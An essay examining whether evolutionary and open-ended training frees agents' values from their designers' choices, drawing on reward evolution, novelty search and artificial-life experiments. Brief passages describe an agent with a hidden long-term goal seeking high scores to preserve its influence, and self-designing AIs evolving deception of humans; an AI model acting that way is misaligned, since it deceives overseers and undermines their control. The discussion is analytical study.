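# Whether open-ended and evolutionary training escapes the designer's value choices

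## The claim, and four things it can mean

Evolutionary training uses variation and selection to produce agents, which are computer programs that take in information about a world, usually a simulated one, and act in it. The designer, the person or team who builds the world and sets the rules of the run, starts with a population of agents. The run then repeats three steps. A variation operator makes new agents from old ones, for example by changing a few instructions at random. A selection criterion determines which agents leave copies. The copies form the next generation. The criterion may be a fitness function (an explicit score that the designer wrote), a pass mark, or only whether an agent lasts long enough in its world to reproduce.

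Some philosophers and AI researchers believe that this method, taken far enough, would produce agents whose values are their own and not their makers'. An agent's values here are the outcomes its own evaluation favours, as shown in what it learns and chooses. The belief is attractive because the designer may never write down anything the agents should want. But designers still make value choices, which are any design decisions that change what the resulting agents seek or avoid, whether or not the designer meant them to.

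### What the loop can do

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a small worked example. In each generation, every copy of an agent chooses between completing its assigned task and observing a rule of conduct. The world rewards the same action for all copies, which is the task action in 80 percent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 percent. Copies that took the rewarded action leave a fixed number of offspring, and the others leave none.

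A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, 80 percent, but a lineage made up only of such copies dies out the first time conduct is rewarded instead. If a share p of the copies chooses the task and the rest choose conduct, the lineage grows in proportion to p in a task generation and to 1 − p in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate therefore depends on 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which peaks where 0.8/p equals 0.2/(1 − p), at p = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage sends four copies in five to the task, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Nobody has to program this split, because it results from the pattern of rewards. The best split can change if copies face separate conditions, or if unsuccessful copies still leave some offspring.

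An open-ended process keeps producing new kinds of things and does not stop at a fixed goal, whereas many evolutionary runs settle on a solution. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues loosely describe it as a continual stream of novel organisms, and they found little agreement on a more exact definition. Natural evolution is the standard example. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) still lists building a credibly open-ended artificial system as an open problem, so the claim about evolved values is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

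Endless novelty is also a weaker property than it sounds, because a system can produce it while following a single preference of the designer's. Alastair Channon, one of the workshop's speakers, observed that continued adaptation is trivial to achieve. If strings of ones and zeros can vary in length, and the designer makes their world favour longer strings, new adaptive traits can keep appearing indefinitely.

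### Selection, reward and value

What selection favours, what an agent's reward signal reinforces and what the agent values can be three different things. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates this with an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Selection favours animals that do not die of poison, but the animal spits out the berry because it tastes bitter, and it needs no notion of poison or reproduction. Heylighen calls this mechanism a "vicarious selector", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell for an internal stand-in for natural selection that rules out an action before the action can kill. The stand-in is imperfect, since some sweet fruit is poisonous. An evolved reward is an internal signal of good and bad that selection has shaped and that the agent learns from.

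The same separation appears in software. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind in which the rewards themselves evolve. Each individual pairs a short program that computes a reward with a policy (the part that chooses actions) trained on that reward. A pair survives if no other policy in the population scores higher on its reward and if its own policy beats one that acts at random. Language models write the new reward programs. One of the test worlds, a card table with nine possible moves, has no built-in task, so everything the policies learn there comes from evolved rewards. The designers set the survival rule and the workings of the world, and these do not evolve.

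An observer cannot tell what an agent values just from knowing the selection criterion. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting high grades from a second model. An agent that wants reward would do well in that training. So would an agent that has an unrelated goal for the distant future and seeks high scores to keep its influence until then. An agent with a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of task, could do equally well. The example concerns reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the reasoning also applies to evolution because selection acts on behaviour, and different sets of values can produce the same behaviour.

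This gap is real, and it explains much of the claim's appeal. Selection can leave the values underdetermined without the designer having left them undetermined, but the two are easy to confuse.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Gudmunsen (2023) makes the strongest statement of the claim in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at the University of Leeds. Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents because humanity could use a non-human point of view to correct its biases, and an agent can offer one only if it has a nature of its own. Such agents, Gudmunsen writes, "would have their own values." Gudmunsen proposes creating them through artificial life, the study of simulated organisms that reproduce, mutate and compete, but finds existing systems inadequate because their designers' "fingerprints" are still on the organisms. The thesis therefore calls for a richer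 simulated world, with its own physics and many ways to survive, run by a designer who does not intervene.

Gudmunsen hedges this in places, granting that any evolving world needs rules for reproduction, something like mutation, and physical laws, and that the designer will have to supply the first simple organisms or a procedure for generating them. One option Gudmunsen offers is to accept these influences and hope they are too weak to matter. The full argument depends on what counts as the causal source of an action and belongs in the discussion of ownership.

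Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the weaker claim that values should develop through interaction rather than be fixed in advance. The criticism applies to any method that trains a system towards a fixed representation of human values, whether that is a reward function, a list of principles or a learned model of people's preferences. Spizzirri gives three reasons why such methods fall short for powerful, autonomous systems. First, records of what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. Second, human values conflict, and there is no common measure to rank them. Third, a widely used system changes the world its designers encoded the values for, so a word like "consent" comes to cover cases they never considered.

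On this account, specification is harmless in itself, and every working system has some. The harm comes from "closure", when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Spizzirri distinguishes four ways this can happen: the system's parameters freeze, its objective stays fixed, human oversight lapses, or the concepts through which it interprets values can no longer change. A system is closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters still change and humans still oversee it. Retraining it every hour would not open it, because it would still optimise towards a fixed objective between retrainings. An open specification would let the system revise both its objective and its concepts through continuing contact with people who argue about morals and react to what it does.

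Spizzirri admits that values formed this way might drift from human ones, that someone might manipulate the process, and that the monitoring could itself become a closed specification. Spizzirri responds with an analogy to children, whose moral development psychologists can watch and sometimes correct. That seems optimistic, because psychologists know what ordinary development looks like from observing many children, and no comparable record exists for artificial agents.

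Spizzirri gives up a fixed, authored text in favor of an open specification, which depends on human moral practice more continuously than a closed one does. It would therefore be a mistake to read Spizzirri as a supporter of independence.

Others make independence part of the system's definition. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) counts an intelligence as open-ended only if it can transform its own goals. This leaves open where the intelligence gets its standards for judging one goal better than another. A proposal can use evolution without claiming this independence. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes evolving neural networks into moral agents, but the networks learn from data about how humans typically behave, so human influence still shapes their values.

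### The simple argument

Neither Gudmunsen nor Spizzirri puts the case as baldly as this, but much of its intuitive force comes from a short argument:

- The designer of an open-ended run specifies no objective for the agents.
- Values that the designer did not specify do not come from the designer.
- So the agents' values are free of the designer.

The premise that there is no objective is not always literally true. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world of language-model agents that supports open-ended behaviour "without pre-specified objectives." *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) lists "No Explicit Fitness Function" among the properties of its system, but explains in the same sentence that the system selects models by how many tasks they pass and how much their skills differ. The phrase there means that nobody optimised for the benchmarks later used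 to judge the models. That is a reasonable use of the phrase, but the system still uses pass rate as a score when selecting models.

Even if some run has no written objective of any kind, the words "come from" pose a larger difficulty. They can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four kinds of independence

Values have content independence when no line of code, reward function, instruction or set of examples states them. Suppose the people in a village don't breed dogs on purpose, but they throw scraps to the dogs that bark at strangers and chase off the ones that snap at children. After enough generations, the village has a breed that is wary of strangers and gentle with children, which no one planned or described. The dogs' temperament has content independence, but the villagers' habits still produced it. If they had fed the quiet dogs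 instead, they would now have quiet dogs. The same is true of the lineage in the example from Brennan and colleagues. Nobody wrote "task four times in five" into it, but if the world rewarded the task in only 60 percent of generations, the fastest-growing split would be 60 to 40.

The village dogs lack counterfactual independence, which holds when the values would have come out the same had the designer chosen differently. Since evolution involves chance, the exact definition uses probabilities. Write P(v | d) for the probability that a run with design d ends in agents with values v. The values are counterfactually independent of the designer, across some set of designs, if P(v | d) is the same for every d in the set. The choice of set matters because values might survive any change to the starting organisms and still vary with every change to the food supply. Chance does not make values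 independent of the design, because an outcome that nobody could have predicted may have had quite different odds under another design. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) adopts the phrase "act unpredictably in a predictable manner" to describe animals. A dog's body, past learning and surroundings limit what it will do, even when nobody can predict its next action.

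Counterfactual independence can also occur without content independence. Suppose an engineer writes a liking for food into the first organisms of a world where anything that fails to eat starves. If the engineer had left it out, selection would have installed it anyway, provided mutation could supply it before the population starved. The essay *Free agents* similarly proposes an agent that starts with an evaluation chosen by the designer and then revises it by reasoning. A commenter objected that the starting evaluation is central unless all such revisions reach roughly the same result wherever they start. Counterfactual independence would require that convergence, and the lack of a written objective does nothing to establish it.

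Loss of control means that no design within the designer's reach produces the values he or she wanted. Heylighen retells a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which designers want a machine to make people happy, let it measure happiness by counting smiles, and get a universe tiled with tiny smiling faces. The machine values what the designers put into it, and it would have valued something else if they had put that in instead. This case therefore involves neither independence of content nor counterfactual independence, but the designers still did not get what they wanted. If Heylighen is right that nobody can write a complete measure of human value, better wording would not have helped. The villagers are in the opposite situation, because they never wrote down a temperament but could change it by changing who gets the scraps.

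Evolution adds other ways for this kind of failure to happen. In the model of *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems design their successors, and human benefit is correlated with reproductive success but can't be fully predicted from it. If there is no limit to how bad things can get for humans, catastrophe is possible even when fitness reaches its maximum. If deceiving people and being useful to them both increase fitness, the systems evolve both traits. The rules of reproduction still matter. The paper tentatively advises basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement, which would be pointless if the choice of criterion had no effect.

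Ownership is a judgement about whether values count as the agent's own or as another agent's imposition, whereas the other three kinds of independence measure influence. Suppose strict parents explicitly teach their daughter to be honest and to work hard. They wrote the values down, other parents would have produced other values, and she turned out as they hoped. By forty she has thought about what they taught her, dropped some of it and kept the honesty. Most people would say the honesty is hers, although it has none of the other three kinds of independence from her parents. But if a kidnapper spins a wheel to decide which religion to drill into a captive, the religion is still an imposition, even though the kidnapper did not choose it and could not have predicted it.

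Heylighen would also require that the agent has to keep itself alive, a condition that the daughter meets and current AI systems do not. In that essay, organisms have "inherent values" because they must keep themselves alive, while language models have only "acquired preferences" taken from designers and users. On this view, a simulated organism that had to maintain itself might have a stronger claim to own its values than a chatbot, even if the organism's designer had chosen every feature of its world. Other accounts base ownership on the agent's history or on how it responds to reasons, and they can give different answers about the same agent.

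The simple argument proves much less than it seems to, because it shows only content independence. If "come from the designer" means "appear in something the designer wrote", then unspecified values do not come from the designer, more or less by definition. The other three meanings depend on facts about what happens under different designs, what the designer can achieve, or how the agent relates to its own values, and the absence of a written objective does not establish any of these facts.

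### Constraints on content and constraints on form

One possible repair is to say that designers of open-ended systems impose only formal constraints. Van Lier and colleagues, who work on robots that keep learning throughout their lives, distinguish design-time constraints that determine the content of a system's behaviour from those that determine only its form. A driverless underground train has constraints of the first kind, because it follows prescriptive rules that leave it no latitude. A constraint of the second kind may be a general heuristic, such as a signal that rewards novelty, surprise or growing competence, which leaves open which goals a robot will set itself and which skills it will acquire. If an evolutionary designer contributed only form, one might say that the content of the agents' values belonged to the agents.

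van Lier and colleagues do not go that far. They are writing about sub-goals, and a footnote sets the choice of final goals aside as a feature of full human autonomy. The robot's overall assignment, to learn as much as possible, still comes from its makers. Extending the distinction to values in general is therefore a further step, and there are reasons to doubt that the line would hold.

A formal rule acquires content once it operates in a particular world. A robot rewarded for novelty may learn to open drawers in a kitchen and climb over rocks on a beach, but in neither place will it come to prefer a quiet room it already knows. The rule specifies no goal, yet it excludes a whole class of them, and the designer's choice of surroundings narrows the rest. In the example from Brennan and colleagues, the rule is to copy whoever took the rewarded action. That rule is purely formal, and all the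 content of the resulting disposition comes from the schedule of rewards, which is a fact about the world. They conclude that for AI systems trained among people, the environment is part of the alignment problem.

The survival rule in Habitats is another good test because it doesn't refer to behaviour. To survive, a policy only has to be the best in the population at its own objective and better than chance. But every policy gets a fixed training budget, so, as Bolouri and colleagues point out, the rule retains rewards that a policy can learn within that budget. The decision about computing time therefore favours certain kinds of goals. An objective that took ten times as long to master would tend to disappear, however interesting it was.

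It seems better to treat form and content as ends of a scale. At the content end, a constraint leaves only one set of values possible in a given world. At the form end, it leaves very many, all about equally likely. Most design decisions fall between the two, and the same decision can move along the scale when the world changes. The distinction still helps describe what a designer wrote, so it can support a claim of content independence, but it cannot show that the designer's choices made no difference.

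Some evidence suggests that leaving more of the form open can strengthen the effect of what the designer put in. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents with different value statements, one of them favouring conservation, built programs to play the number puzzle 2048. When the agents had to keep a fixed engine, the average final scores under the different values spread over 0.70 standard deviations. When they could rewrite the whole program, the spread was 1.81. The experiment covers one game and measures performance, so it is weak evidence about what the agents would value in the long run. In a preliminary analysis of agents that rewrote their own value statements, most of the new statements became highly specific to the assigned task.

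## How evolution produces goals that nobody wrote

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function, which turns what happens to an agent into a score that the agent learns from. The best evidence for content independence comes from systems where the reward function evolves and nobody writes it.

### An inherited sense of better and worse

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the classic example in 1991. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in, and walls. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number that represents how good its present situation is. Agents inherit the starting weights of both networks, with mutations, but only the action network changes during an agent's life.

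After each move, the agent subtracts its previous evaluation from its new one. If the evaluation went up, learning makes that move more likely in that situation, and if it went down, less likely. Suppose the evaluation network in one lineage gives 0.4 to open ground and 0.7 to a plant within reach. Its members will learn to approach plants. A lineage with those two numbers swapped will learn to walk away from them, and will starve. After enough generations, most of the survivors will treat plants as good, although no line of the program scores a plant as good.

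But the program does specify what plants do. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt this world and published the code, because the original report left out most of the settings. In the rebuilt version, a plant gives 100 units of energy, a step uses 0.3, and a carnivore's attack takes a tenth of an agent's full health. An agent needs 60 units of energy to reproduce, and dies if its energy or health reaches zero. Anyone who read these numbers could guess that the survivors would come to like plants.

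Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent, stopped every trial at 2,000 time steps, and recorded how long the population lasted. Populations of agents with both inheritance and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average. Populations that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,015 steps. Populations that inherited but did not learn lasted 837 steps, slightly less than the 864 steps for agents that wandered at random.

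The design works, then, but in runs this short, inheritance added only about 60 steps of survival to what learning achieved without it. The designers' choice to replace the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules added about 200. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not examine what the evaluation networks had come to favour, so we can learn little from the trials about how far selection had shaped the agents' values. Ackley and Littman's own observations about inherited evaluations came from runs of more than three million steps.

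### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in a general form in 2010. They separate the fitness function, which scores a whole life, from the reward function, which guides learning from moment to moment. The optimal reward is the one whose learner scores highest on fitness, averaged over a range of worlds. With slightly simplified symbols:

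r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where w ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), w⟩

Evaluating a candidate reward r starts with drawing a world w from the distribution P and putting the learner A into it with r as its reward. Over its life, the learner produces a history h of everything it sensed and did. The fitness function F turns that history into a number, and E is the average of that number over many worlds and lives. The optimal reward r* is the candidate in the set R with the highest average.

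The designer here supplies the distribution of worlds, the fitness measure, the set of possible rewards, the learning algorithm and the length of a life. The designer does not supply r*, but changing any of these five things can change it.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of its corners. The boxes' corners vary between worlds but stay fixed during a life. A closed box contains food, which escapes if the agent opens the box but doesn't eat on the next step. Fitness is the number of meals the agent eats. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

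They searched 54,000 reward functions by computer rather than simulating evolution, which makes no difference to the definition of r*. The best reward function in that version gives a high reward for having just eaten. It also gives a hungry agent −0.01 when a box is springing open and −0.05 the rest of the time, so opening boxes is the least penalized thing a hungry agent can do. Agents with this reward spend the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks like play, although nobody had to specify a preference for play. By the time food appears, they know the way to the boxes and how to open them.

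The designers still did much to make it possible. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, partly so that it could encourage playing with them. They also made an open box close with a probability of 0.1 at each step. According to a footnote, they chose this figure by experiment so that running between the two boxes would earn more reward than waiting at one. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. At a probability of 0.5, the average wait would be two steps, and the best reward would probably have produced an agent that moved around less. Although the closing rate looks like a minor detail of the environment, it is therefore a value choice.

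### Red food and blue food

A smaller, invented case shows the dependence more clearly. Suppose a meadow has two foods. Red food gives 3 units of energy and blue food gives 2, and reaching either uses 1 unit. An agent eats one item per turn for 100 turns, and its fitness is the net energy it has gained at the end. Each agent's reward makes it like either red food or blue food. Agents that like red finish with 100 × (3 − 1) = 200 units and agents that like blue finish with 100 × (2 − 1) = 100, so selection favours a liking for red.

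If the designer then moves the red food up a hill, where reaching it uses up the 3 units of energy it provides, agents that like red gain nothing from each meal. Agents that like blue still gain 1 unit, so the evolved taste flips to blue, though nobody wrote either taste into the agents.

If c is the penalty for eating red food, selection favors red when 3 − c is greater than 1, or when c is below 2. The taste for red is therefore counterfactually independent of the designer across all penalties below 2, but not across a range that includes higher ones. A designer who knows this can select for a taste for blue by setting the penalty above 2, without mentioning blue.

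The other terms in the formula matter too:

- **The distribution of worlds.** Suppose a share q of meadows have the hill and agents can't know in advance which kind they will be born into. A taste for red then gains 2(1 − q) per meal on average, against 1 for blue, so red wins if q is below one half.
- **The fitness measure.** If the designer scores energy eaten instead of energy gained, red wins at any cost, by 3 to 2.
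- **The set of rewards.** If agents can also have a liking for net energy itself, one inherited reward can teach them to eat red in the flat meadow and blue in the hilly one.
- **The learner and its lifetime.** An agent that likes net energy has to find out which food supplies it. If it learns slowly or dies young, an inborn taste for the usual winner may serve it better.

The change of terrain that reverses an evolved liking for red leaves a liking for net energy unchanged. A richer set of possible rewards can therefore make evolved values less sensitive to some of the designer's choices, such as the terrain, but only if the designer has given the agents some way to sense net energy.

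### Why an evolved reward parts from fitness

Agents selected for fitness often value something else, partly because wanting fitness directly can be a poor way to achieve it. In a second test by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the worm's square.

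The fitness function counted only the worms a bird ate. A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average in a life of 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, a bird ate 408.7. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not recently done in that place, so this bird values novelty as well as worms.

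The bird needs its curiosity because its picture of the world is faulty. It plans as if its current view contained everything relevant to finding the next worm, so it keeps expecting worms where it found them before, and without a reward for novelty it gets stuck. Singh and colleagues think a major function of such rewards is to make up for the agent's limits. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting only descendants, while an agent without one does better if it also values things like food and sex. A designer who gives an agent a better memory or a longer life may therefore change what it evolves to want.

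Evolved rewards can also go out of date. A lineage that evolved on the flat meadow will still like red food when the hill appears. That won't change until a mutation produces a different preference and selection spreads it, and the lineage may die out first.

A reward can go out of date even if the designer leaves the world alone. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) points out that the other agents are part of each agent's environment. When they learn or evolve, the behaviour that leaves the most descendants changes, and the best reward changes with it. For example, a taste for a food that few others eat is an advantage until the others acquire it too. So there is no clear fixed point at which reward and fitness would agree.

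Abrantes and colleagues dealt with this by writing a fixed reward instead of evolving one. It is based on how well an agent's genes survive and reproduce, including the copies carried by its relatives. In two simple worlds, it produced agents that were better at surviving and reproducing their genes than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. They describe this reward as "given by God" and therefore possible only in a simulation. It keeps reward in line with fitness but gives up content independence, because the designers have written down what the agents should pursue.

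Ackley and Littman found another way for reward and fitness to separate, which they called shielding. If agents are born with an action network that already behaves well, a bad evaluation network does them little harm, so selection stops removing it and the evaluation can drift. Of all the cases here, shielded evaluations may come closest to escaping the influence of the designer's world, since nothing in that world selects for their content. But this lasts only while they have little effect on what the agent does. If the designer lengthened the agents' lives enough for learning to override instinct, the drifted evaluations would affect behavior and selection would act on them again.

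### Rewards that change under pressure to survive

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested whether a population can correct its own rewards once they have become harmful. The test used simulated creatures called Ents, which eat plants, mate and die in a three-dimensional world. Bailey wrote no fitness function for them, and a population either keeps itself going or dies out.

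An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven parts, which cover food, offspring, pain and four kinds of goods. Bailey set the starting coefficients by hand, at 1 for offspring and 0.3 for food. Picking up a coin also earned 0.3, although coins were useless and collecting them took time and energy.

The coefficients change according to the rewards a mother has received, not by random mutation. Each Ent inherits from its mother a set of coefficients and an expectation of how much reward each part should have brought in by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares its actual rewards with these expectations. If coins have brought in more than expected, the offspring gets a slightly higher coefficient for coins, and if they have brought in less, a slightly lower one. Selection acts on the coefficients because Ents with more offspring pass on more of these adjustments.

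Bailey first found that a constant supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds wiped out every population, because the Ents collected coins instead of eating and mating. In the main experiment, the supply began at 10 coins every ten seconds and rose steadily to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 simulated seconds. The table shows how many populations survived, depending on what could change during the run. In these runs, genes determine the Ents' physical traits, such as size and lifespan, but not their rewards.

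| What could change | Survived the slower rise | Survived the faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone did not save a population, because the Ents only got better at pursuing a reward that was killing them. When the rewards could change, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, and the Ents stopped giving up food and mates for coins. When the genes could change as well, populations died out under the faster rise. Bailey suggests that the harmful part of the extra variation reduced the population before the rewards could adjust.

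When everything could change, the slower rise led the Ents to evolve smaller bodies and shorter lives. Their numbers grew enormously, and eventually they collected coins about as fast as the coins arrived. Yet their coefficient for coins had also fallen to about 0.03, so two populations with much the same reward treated coins differently. An observer who judged their values only by how many coins they collected would have been wrong.

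Bailey then changed what coins did. When a coin gave an Ent energy and made it more likely to reproduce, the coefficient for coins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower rise, and their coefficient for coins fell to about 0.01. With a stronger poison and the faster rise, all 12 died out.

Calling the results the Ents' own evolved values requires caution for two reasons. First, all the Ents share one learned policy, so an individual's inherited coefficients affect its behaviour only through what they add to the common training. The coefficients therefore describe the values of the population better than those of any one Ent. Second, the reward function includes a penalty of 1 for dying before the end of an Ent's natural lifespan, which is hard to reconcile with Bailey's statement that the Ents adapt "without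 being explicitly encouraged to survive". This penalty is the only one of the function's seven parts whose coefficient can never change. The Ents' aversion to an early death therefore lacks the content independence of their eventual indifference to coins.

### What the designer's choices still decide

Bailey's last experiment comes closest to testing counterfactual independence. Bailey trained a new population in a world without coins, with a coefficient for coins close to zero, and then introduced coins. The coefficient stayed near zero, whereas in the earlier experiment it had started at 0.3 and fallen nearly to zero. The Ents therefore ended up with roughly the same coefficient from both of Bailey's starting values. This is a real but narrow case of counterfactual independence, and it concerns the number that looks most like a statement of values.

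But when Bailey introduced the beneficial coins to a population that also started near zero, the coefficient rose to 1. The result depended heavily on Bailey's rule for what a coin does to an Ent's body and no longer on the starting reward, which Bailey also wrote.

A defender of evolved values could reply that these worlds are tiny. In the meadow, one number determines one taste, but in a rich world thousands of features would interact, and perhaps no single design choice would matter much. That is possible, and some evolved values, such as a liking for food, would probably survive many changes of design. Singh and colleagues expect this pattern because, in their framework, the evolved reward captures what stays constant across worlds, and learning within a lifetime deals with the rest.

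However, that kind of stability comes from what the worlds have in common, and it tends to hold more for general values than for specific ones. For example, a liking for whatever provides energy might appear in every meadow, but a liking for red only in some. Even a value that seems basic can depend on a feature the designer can change. Bailey's Ents began with a coefficient of 0.3 for eating, which fell to 0.04 in the populations that received the weaker of the two beneficial coins.

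## Fitness criteria, from a written score to survival alone

Evolving the reward does not remove the selection criterion. Singh and colleagues still counted their agents' meals. Bailey wrote no fitness function, but the rules of the Ents' world still determined which Ents left offspring. The simple argument starts from the premise that the designer of an open-ended run specifies no objective. We can test this premise by looking at how much designers have removed from the selection criterion and where the removed content went.

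### How much a score contains

Researchers in evolutionary robotics evolve the programs that control robots, and they have specified fitness in varying degrees of detail. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts the field's fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about the solution. The table gives an example of each class for a robot that should learn to find a light.

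| Class | What might earn a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copying the recorded commands of a human driver | Very high |
| Behavioural | Pointing at the light and moving forward | High |
| Functional incremental | Moving at all, then, in later generations, approaching the light | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Reaching the light, plus time spent pointing at it | Moderate |
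| Environmental incremental | Reaching the light in rooms with more and more walls | Moderate |
| Competitive | Reaching the light while rivals get in the way | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Reaching the light by any means | Very low |

Even a short behavioural function can contain a detailed picture of the solution. In 1996, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada wanted a small wheeled robot to drive around a maze without hitting the walls. At each moment, they scored it by

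f = mean(v₁, v₂) × (1 − √|v₁ − v₂|) × (1 − s)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two wheels and s is the strongest reading from the sensors that detect nearby objects. The first factor rewards speed, the second rewards driving straight and the third rewards keeping away from walls. A robot with both wheels at 0.8 and a sensor reading of 0.1 scores 0.72. If one wheel stops, the score falls to about 0.04. After 50 generations, the best controller could drive around the maze indefinitely.

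In a second experiment, Floreano and Mondada wanted the robot to return to a light from time to time, as if to recharge. They dropped the factor for driving straight from the score and added no term for the light or for returning to it. Instead, they gave the robot a reason to return through a simulated battery that ran down after a while. The designers had put some of what they wanted into the rules of the robot's world rather than the score.

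The scale from Nelson and colleagues measures how much a designer specifies about how a robot does its task, and a fitness function can rank very low on it while fixing the goal completely. Their example of an aggregate function counts the objects a robot has brought to a nest by the end of a trial. The robot may find and carry the objects in any way, but the designer has chosen the goal of getting them to the nest.

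*The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) describes a deliberate use of this difference. The researchers scored the robots only on time spent over food and gave no bonus for sending signals or approaching a partner, because a bonus would have made signalling part of the objective. Any signalling that evolves under this score has content independence, but the robots' attraction to food does not.

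Aggregate functions also have trouble at the start of evolution if a task is hard, because every random controller in the first generation scores zero and selection cannot favor any of them. One remedy is to start with a tailored function and switch to an aggregate one when some robots can just about do the task, but this brings the designer's knowledge back into the early generations. Nelson and colleagues add that designers contribute knowledge through the choice of sensors, training environments and starting conditions too. They consider the fitness function the most explicit of these ways to contribute knowledge, but their scale does not measure the others.

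### Rewarding difference instead of progress

One way to remove the goal from selection is to reward agents for doing something new. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had a practical reason for trying this. A score for progress can lead evolution into a dead end, as when a robot in a maze gets closest to the exit by driving into a blind alley beside it. Their method, novelty search, ignores progress and keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It compares each new candidate x with the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, called μ₁ to μₖ, and gives it the average distance as its score:

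ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Candidates with high scores reproduce, and any candidate above a set threshold enters the archive. In the maze, novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to produce a robot that reached the exit than the same algorithm did when it rewarded closeness to the exit. It also evolved two-legged walkers that went further than those evolved to maximize distance.

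The formula has no term for reaching an exit or for walking, but someone has to write the distance function, dist. Lehman and Stanley say that "like the fitness function, this measure must be fitted to the domain."

Suppose the archive holds three robots that stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres down a corridor, all driving at 1 metre per second, and k is 2. One new robot drives at the same speed and stops at 9 metres. Another drives at 6 metres per second and stops at 3 metres. If dist compares stopping places, the first new robot scores 5.5 and the second 0.5. If dist compares speeds, they score 0 and 5. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the designer gets robots that explore or robots that vary their speed, though in either case the designer could truthfully report having set no goal.

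Robots evolved by novelty search need not seek novelty themselves, unlike the simulated bird of Singh and colleagues. The selection criterion rewards novelty, but a selected robot may drive to the same unusual corner every time. The criterion also stops rewarding any behaviour that becomes common. Lehman and Stanley describe how novelty search first rewards walking robots for falling over in new ways, until those ways run out and only a robot that stays upright can do something new. A disposition can last under this selection if it keeps making new behaviours possible, as balance does.

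A designer could let a computer learn the measure of difference instead of writing it. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, do this for Lenia, a system of moving patterns that look somewhat like microbes. A neural network learns to compress each pattern into a short list of numbers, and patterns count as different if their lists are far apart. Lorantos and Spector also reward patterns for staying stable over time. If they rewarded exploration alone, they expect the patterns would explode or fade away and the study would lose its biological relevance. They call all their objectives "intrinsic" because they compare individuals with one another instead of measuring progress towards a final goal. The term fits how the ranking works, but the preference for stable patterns comes from what the researchers find worth studying.

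### A pass mark in place of a ranking

Novelty search did well in the maze partly because the walls kept the robots in. When the robots could get out, the search became unproductive because they had endless places to wander, as Soros, Cheney and Stanley recount in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016). Lehman and Stanley therefore added a minimal criterion that a robot had to meet before it could reproduce, which in this case was staying inside the maze.

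Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, go further and drop the ranking, leaving only the pass mark. They argue that open-ended evolution requires one, because if every organism can reproduce regardless of what it does, nothing stops the population from settling into trivial behaviour. The first organism must already meet the pass mark, since otherwise it could not reproduce and the run would end.

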